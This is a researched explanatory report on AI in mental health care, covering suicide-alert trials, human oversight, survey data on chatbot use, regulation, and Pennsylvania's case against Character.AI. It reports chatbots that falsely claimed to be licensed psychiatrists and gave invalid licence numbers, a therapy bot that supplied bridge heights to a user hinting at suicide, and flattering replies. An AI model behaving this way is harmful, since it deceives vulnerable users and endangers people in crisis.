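An alert helps only if someone responds to it. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians responded to alerts in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Their software used health records to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days, and flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits where the estimate was 2% or higher. In about half of the flagged visits, chosen at random, the clinician saw a pop-up window. In the rest, the clinician saw only a line of text in the patient's summary panel.

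Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of those with the quiet notice. They recorded an assessment in 22% of pop-up visits and 4% of quiet-notice visits, compared with 8% for similar patients a year earlier, when there were no alerts. The design of an alert can therefore make a tenfold difference to how often clinicians decide to assess risk, but even with the pop-up, they recorded no assessment in nearly four out of five visits.

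The clinicians were not necessarily careless. The software estimated an average risk of about 3%, so most flagged patients were not about to attempt suicide. Those estimates imply about 19 attempts within 30 days among the 561 patients, yet the records show none in either group. Either the software greatly overestimated the risk, or the records missed attempts that patients never reported or that other hospitals treated. Either way, the trial can't show whether the alerts prevented any harm.

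*Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* confirms that alerts also take up clinicians' time, and notes that it is still uncertain how effective the resulting interventions are.

Evidence on chatbots is weaker still. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of conversational AI for people with cancer, found some human oversight in 15 of 24 reports. But the count included experts who had only helped to develop the chatbot or check its content, so the number with anyone monitoring users may be far lower. The review also cites a 2026 study of generative AI mental health chatbots, which found that plans for referring people in crisis were often underdeveloped and few projects monitored harm systematically.

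Without such monitoring, nobody can say what usually happens to users after a chatbot refers them to a crisis line. They may call and get help, or hang up while on hold. Therabot's 15 safety interventions show that staff made contact, but not whether anyone received care. A service could ask users for permission to contact them a day and a week after a referral. People who don't reply may be the ones who came to harm, so the service would also need permission to check health records or call a relative.

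### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight required. The policies still make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge of checking them. They also make it easy to blame that person when a tool fails.

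His argument applies easily to mental health. Suppose a clinic buys a triage tool that often underestimates the risk to patients who write in a second language. If the rules require only that a nurse approve each result, the clinic can keep using the tool and tell patients that a professional makes every decision. The nurse may have two minutes per case and no way to see that the tool keeps making this error, but if a patient dies, the investigation will start with her because she signed the approval.

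Human oversight is more likely to miss errors when its supporters don't specify how it should work. In *Responsible AI in mental healthcare*, people from industry, universities and public health agreed that AI needs human oversight, but few explained how it would work. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reports that patients, carers and the public also consistently stressed its importance. But *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* warns that an unspecified "human-in-the-loop" may offer more symbolic reassurance than protection.

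eMHIC's *New Research Explores the Future of AI Regulation in Digital Mental Health* reports the main conclusions of a review based on an MHRA symposium on AI in digital mental health, published in the journal DIGITAL HEALTH in August 2026. The review treats human oversight as critical, particularly where AI informs clinical decisions or talks directly to people seeking help. Having a person approve the AI's output in advance is least practical in these direct conversations.

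Besides oversight, however, the review calls for monitoring of harm and of changes in the model during use, diverse data, and products that people with experience of mental illness help to design. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) similarly considers oversight by clinicians or industry alone inadequate, and wants stricter regulation where people have little chance to intervene. Green's objection is much weaker against policies like these, because they do not use the human reviewer as a substitute for a good product.

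Blame for a missed error is harder to assign. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* notes that clinicians remain responsible for clinical decisions even when AI contributes substantially to them, and raises the question of what counts as reasonable reliance on an algorithm. The experiments suggest part of an answer. A psychologist who signs a note without reading it has not done her job. But if careful, trained doctors regularly accept a certain kind of plausible error, a clinician who reads the output and misses that error has acted much like her peers. In that case, it would be fairer to ask why the maker and the clinic relied on her to catch it.

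This is a reason to find out what reviewers can catch before counting them as a safeguard, but not a reason to remove them. Therabot's staff corrected 13 replies that would otherwise have stood.

### How could oversight work better?

*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends set procedures for overriding the AI and dashboards that explain its output. The override procedures seem more promising, because explanations helped little in the experiments. A nurse who disagrees with a triage score should be able to change it in one step, without writing a justification that isn't required of colleagues who accept the score.

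Another idea is to make clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's. The dermatologists did this but still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Recording an opinion first is still useful because it lets a clinic count how often the AI changes a clinician's mind and in which direction.

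Clinics can also set aside time for review and use some of it for blind checks. Headway's AI saved its auditors about 32 hours over 2,677 notes. Having a second auditor read 5% of those notes without seeing the AI's recommendations would take about 20 hours. That would use most of the time saved, but it would show whether auditors were passing notes on self-harm that they would have failed without the AI.

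A clinic could also test human oversight by planting known errors. It could add a few scripted conversations to the queue read by the people who review its chatbot, some with obvious threats of suicide and some with hints, and count how many the reviewers flag. Reviewers should know about the test, because telling them is fair and may keep them alert.

For makers, the most important change would be to test the clinician and the software together, because combining a good clinician with a good model does not necessarily improve results. According to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer, and the pair did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

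A useful trial would compare clinicians alone, the software alone and the two together, and report separately on the cases where the software was wrong. The software's maker should also describe the oversight in enough detail for a clinic to copy it. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* suggests stating who is responsible, what training they have, what data they monitor, when they intervene and what power they have to change a patient's care.

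If the software performed better alone than with a human reviewer, requiring people to approve every output would make care worse, and the clinic might do better to have them handle only uncertain or dangerous cases. If reviewers caught few of the software's errors, the manufacturer could no longer list their review as an effective control in its risk file.

The MHRA and NICE opened their sandbox for mental health AI to applicants on 23 November 2026, according to MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). If a company in the sandbox says clinicians supervise its chatbot, the regulators could ask it to show how many planted errors those clinicians find.

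## Where does the guidance fail to reach actual use?

Most people who talk to AI about their mental health use ChatGPT and similar assistants. A company that wants to sell an AI treatment in Britain has good reason to join the regulators' sandbox, but the makers of these assistants have much less reason, because they don't sell them as treatment. Critics also see gaps in the rules for wellness apps and clinicians' own use of AI, and in safety testing and enforcement. Other critics think the rules already go too far and take help away from people who have no therapist.

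### General-purpose chatbots

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for their mental health differ, partly because the questions differ. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked adults whether they had sought mental health information or advice from AI, which could mean only looking up a symptom. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) and *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) cover the narrower subject of emotional support. A British poll in Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* covered any support for mental health or wellbeing.

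Results for young people vary even more. The main sources are RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers*, and a University of Oxford study that Dolan (2026) describes in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*.

| Source | Group | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | US adults, early 2026 | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% (28% of under-30s) |
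| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support | 10% (20% of under-30s) |
| Mental Health UK | UK adults, November 2025 | Support for mental health or wellbeing | 37% |
| RAND | Americans aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Ages 13 to 17, England and Wales | Mental health support | 25% |
| Dolan | Students in England, early 2025 | Mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |

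The two results for England differ about ninefold. The Oxford team surveyed 24,132 students, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and listed chatbots among many possible sources of support, from websites to clinics. A teenager who had asked ChatGPT how to get over an argument might not have counted that as mental health support. Nearly 8,000 other students quit the survey before reaching the question. Dolan also cites a review that found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, so no single figure is very reliable.

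Growth is easier to establish because RAND asked similar questions in two successive years. The share of young Americans who used chatbots for mental health help rose from 13.1% to 19.2%, close to the share who had received professional counselling. People in greater distress also seem more likely to use AI for help. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for this purpose, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

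Most people who use AI for mental health support choose products not designed for mental health care. In the British poll, 66% of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health used a general-purpose one and 29% a specialised one, according to Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) gives a similar figure, 69%, for young people who seek support from AI.

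Device law mostly doesn't apply to these assistants because their makers claim no medical purpose. The makers therefore don't have to run a trial in people with depression, keep a risk file on missed suicidal statements, or report serious incidents to a device regulator. Some of the harm comes to light elsewhere. According to Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026), the British charity had received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but they made up nearly 10% of all its safeguarding concerns in the first half of that year. Greater awareness may explain part of the increase.

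Medical device law is arguably the wrong tool for an assistant that also writes emails and plans holidays, but other laws can cover some of what it misses. California and New York require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol whatever their makers claim, although it is not always clear which general assistants count as companions. A law could apply the same duty to any chatbot with a large audience and require the maker to test the protocol.

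Clinicians can also reach some of these users by asking about AI, as the American Psychological Association advises. RAND found that 63% of young users had told nobody about their use. But young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot, so asking at appointments would reach many users. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes a survey in which 77% of US psychologists reported having patients who used AI.

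### Wellness apps used as therapy

Specialised apps can also avoid device law if their makers claim only that they support well-being. The FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, so outside the TEMPO pilot, an American who downloads an AI app to relieve depression gets a product that no regulator has checked for this purpose.

Even before generative AI, app makers often implied they had more evidence than they did. In 2019, Mark Larsen and colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* of 73 highly ranked mental health apps. About two-thirds claimed to be effective, such as by improving symptoms or mood, but only one cited published research in its app store description. The study is too old to show how many of today's apps make such claims without citing research.

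Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, searched the Apple and Google app stores for "AI mental health" and compared the regulatory status, safeguards and other features of the 13 apps it found. It added ChatGPT to the comparison because young people so often reported using it for support. A regulator that checked only the apps found by such a search would miss one of the most popular products.

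Stricter rules on claims may only change the words makers use. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the company behind Earkick, a mental health chatbot, had stopped calling it an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care". The company's chief executive said it had started using therapy terms partly because users did in their reviews. The new label may lower some people's expectations, but it doesn't change how the chatbot answers someone who feels hopeless.

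A wellness app that offers a breathing exercise or a mood diary arguably doesn't need a clinical trial. The case for skipping a trial is weaker when the app offers open-ended conversation, because the user can raise any subject. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice*, which more than 2,000 US and Canadian psychiatrists answered in early 2026, 77% supported requiring FDA clearance for AI mental health or therapy apps, and 86% wanted evidence-based standards.

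A rule requiring regulatory clearance would miss apps that avoid medical language unless it also applied to apps based on what they do. As an easier first step, app stores could show whether a regulator has authorised each product and for what use. Users could then see that a self-care chatbot was not authorised to treat depression, although some would download it anyway.

### Clinicians' own use of AI

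Professional guidance mostly assumes that a clinician or employer chooses a suitable tool, checks it and tells the client. Surveys suggest that many therapists have started with ChatGPT instead.

*Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 766 professionals in 30 countries between January and March 2026. Of these, 418 (54.6%) had used generative AI in their psychotherapy work at least once. Of these users, 85% had used ChatGPT, while only 2% had used Heidi, a product made for healthcare. The most common purpose was help with treatment planning (42%), slightly ahead of administrative tasks.

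Few respondents had much guidance from their workplace or profession. Only 18.3% of all respondents had taken part in AI training in the previous year. An employer or professional organisation had encouraged 18.1% to use AI and prohibited 8.2% from using it, and about three-quarters reported neither. More than half the respondents worked in Germany, and professionals interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so these figures don't describe therapists in general.

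The share of US psychologists who had never used AI at work fell from 71% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*. Most psychiatrists did not use AI in their practice in early 2026, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026).

Outside the main jurisdictions, Johnson's team surveyed 278 clinicians for *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (2026). Of these, 33.1% used AI every day for work involving clients, such as transcribing sessions or translating, and about 20% used it at least weekly for formal diagnosis. These respondents were volunteers too, so the rates may overstate use among clinicians generally.

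The team also interviewed 12 clinicians, and eight described patchy workplace rules. One clinician's workplace had banned ChatGPT in favour of Microsoft's Copilot. Another knew many colleagues who used AI privately without clear permission. One participant described putting clients' complex problems into ChatGPT to "see what it comes up with".

Neither survey reports how many clients had agreed to these uses of AI. Blease and colleagues also did not ask whether therapists had entered information that could identify a client, or whether they had checked the AI's suggestions before using them. A therapist who asks for a general worksheet on sleep doesn't need a client's consent, but one who pastes in session notes may be breaching confidentiality. Future surveys should ask about specific acts, because "uses AI for treatment planning" could describe either therapist.

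It is reasonable to argue that much of this use is harmless and that many clinicians are cautious. In Johnson's survey, clinicians who lacked confidence in judging AI output had about a quarter of other respondents' odds of using it daily with clients. But greater confidence did not mean greater skill in the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, where clinicians who knew more about machine learning were more confident and less accurate.

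Bans may also lead staff to hide their AI use. An approved tool, with a one-page list of what staff may enter into it, would probably protect clients better than a ban that staff evade on their phones. Therapists in private practice have no employer to provide this, so they would need something similar from their professional association.

### Do chatbots still give unsafe replies?

Independent researchers do much of the public testing of general-purpose chatbots, because device law doesn't require the chatbots' makers to do it. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford and other universities tested several language models and commercial therapy chatbots. In one test, they gave the language models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as "Would you work closely with this person?" The models showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol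 dependence than towards depression.

The team then tested replies to messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania and other problems. In one message, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, and a therapy chatbot replied with a bridge's height. Human therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the messages, and the commercial therapy chatbots did much worse.

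Ryan McBain, who also led the RAND survey of young people, published a different test in August 2025. His team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers. Clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions and never directly answered the most dangerous ones, but all three chatbots were inconsistent with the questions in between.

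Newer models did better on the makers' own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations for its test, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to all 1.2 million. But if 1% of them got an unsafe reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

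Single-message tests may also make chatbots look safer than they are. Common Sense Media, a US charity that rates media for children, tested leading chatbots with Stanford researchers and published the results in November 2025. The chatbots handled many explicit statements about self-harm well, but often missed warning signs spread over a longer conversation. For example, a teenager might mention poor sleep in one message and giving away a guitar ten messages later.

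Companies have since replaced the models in all these tests, so the old failure rates don't apply to current models, which are much more capable and probably recognise danger more often. The 2025 results are better but don't show that unsafe replies have stopped.

In a simpler failure, some chatbots were still falsely claiming to be licensed doctors in 2026. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, which listed ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose or created a doctor character, gave it symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when asked. The test shows that these products allowed such claims, but not how often ordinary users come across them.

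Companies now consult clinicians and voluntarily publish some test results, which is useful, but a company that writes its own test also sets the pass mark and can stop publishing when scores fall. The independent benchmarks the FDA is considering would be more reliable, but as proposed they would cover only medical devices. Outside researchers could run the same tests on general-purpose assistants after each major update if the makers gave them early access.

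### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

The clearest enforcement case so far also concerns false claims to be a clinician, and it relies on an ordinary medical licensing law rather than a new AI statute. No fines under the 2025 therapy laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah appear to be public, though companies have changed or withdrawn products without being fined.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on 1 May 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

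The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. She mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She also said she had trained at Imperial College London and was licensed in the UK and Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

Pennsylvania argues that the company behind Character.AI practised medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor, and is asking the court to stop this. The state's Medical Practice Act allows such an order without proof that anyone was injured, which makes the case much easier than one about a suicide. The state also doesn't have to show that Character.AI is a medical device.

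Character.AI's general notice that its characters are fictional is weak protection when a character repeatedly claims to be licensed, because a user with delusions or a lonely 14-year-old may believe the claim. A court might still accept that nobody should mistake a role-playing character for a real doctor.

Even if the state wins, it can't police such claims by hand. Users had created more than 18 million characters on the platform. An investigator who spent ten minutes on each would need about 1,700 years of full-time work. An effective order would have to require the company to block every character on the service from claiming to hold a licence, and to test whether users can get around the block.

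The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, Pennsylvania and many other states told the court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that any sale must address, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states reserved the right to object to a sale, but their notice was not itself an objection or a lawsuit. Its wording suggests that Pennsylvania's case was still unresolved in mid-October.

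Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but US law generally allows a state to continue a case that enforces its regulatory powers. Pennsylvania could therefore keep seeking its order, although collecting any money would be harder. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running.

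The characters could therefore outlast the company that Pennsylvania sued. The buyer would have to obey the same licensing law, but an order against the old company might not automatically bind the buyer, so Pennsylvania might have to sue again. The state's safest way to avoid that would be a condition of sale that bars the characters from claiming to be licensed clinicians.

### People who have no therapist

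The opposite criticism is that every added rule makes help harder to get for people who already have too little. Many people turn to AI because they lack care. KFF found that 30% of uninsured American adults had used it for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. Among people under 30 who had used AI for any health question, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

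In the British poll reported by Healthcare Management, 24% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health cited long waits for support, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. The shortage of care is much worse in some other countries. Johnson cites World Health Organization figures showing that in some places as few as one in ten people with a severe mental illness get any treatment.

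But lack of access only partly explains why people use AI. Mind found that 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health did so instead of getting formal support. Of that group, 18% could not get formal support (about 11% of all the chatbot users in the survey) and 31% preferred AI (about 19%). HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans who had recently used AI for health information did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, while 14% could not.

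Chatbots sometimes replace friends as well as therapists. In BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, 31% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of talking to a friend about their mental health, and 20% instead of speaking to a therapist. But in the Oxford study, 92% of students who used chatbots had also received other support, and 63% still wanted more. Many of these students may be using chatbots to supplement support that isn't enough.

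It is hard to know how much help a stricter rule would take away. RAND found that 92% of young users thought the advice was at least somewhat helpful, but its researchers warned that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter. Polls may also miss people who came to serious harm. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 36% of US adults believe chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, while 17% believe the opposite. Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, yet 41% of them think chatbots do more harm and 23% think they do more good.

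The access argument is strongest against bans and expensive requirements that apply only to specialised products. After Illinois restricted AI therapy, the makers of Ash, a mental health support app, blocked users there and complained that the law had left general chatbots alone. Woebot's founder blamed its closure largely on the cost of meeting FDA requirements. People who lose either app can still use ChatGPT. The present rules therefore burden companies that openly offer treatment the most, while most people seeking help use products that the rules burden little.

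The argument is much weaker against rules that leave the service available. A tested crisis protocol, a ban on false licence claims and a link for reporting harm don't stop anyone from using a chatbot at night. They do cost money, which would be harder on a small company than on OpenAI. Regulators could provide a shared set of test conversations and require larger services to test more often. They could also allow supervised use of products that claim to treat depression while a trial is under way. People without a therapist could then get help sooner, and the maker would still have to find out whether the product works.
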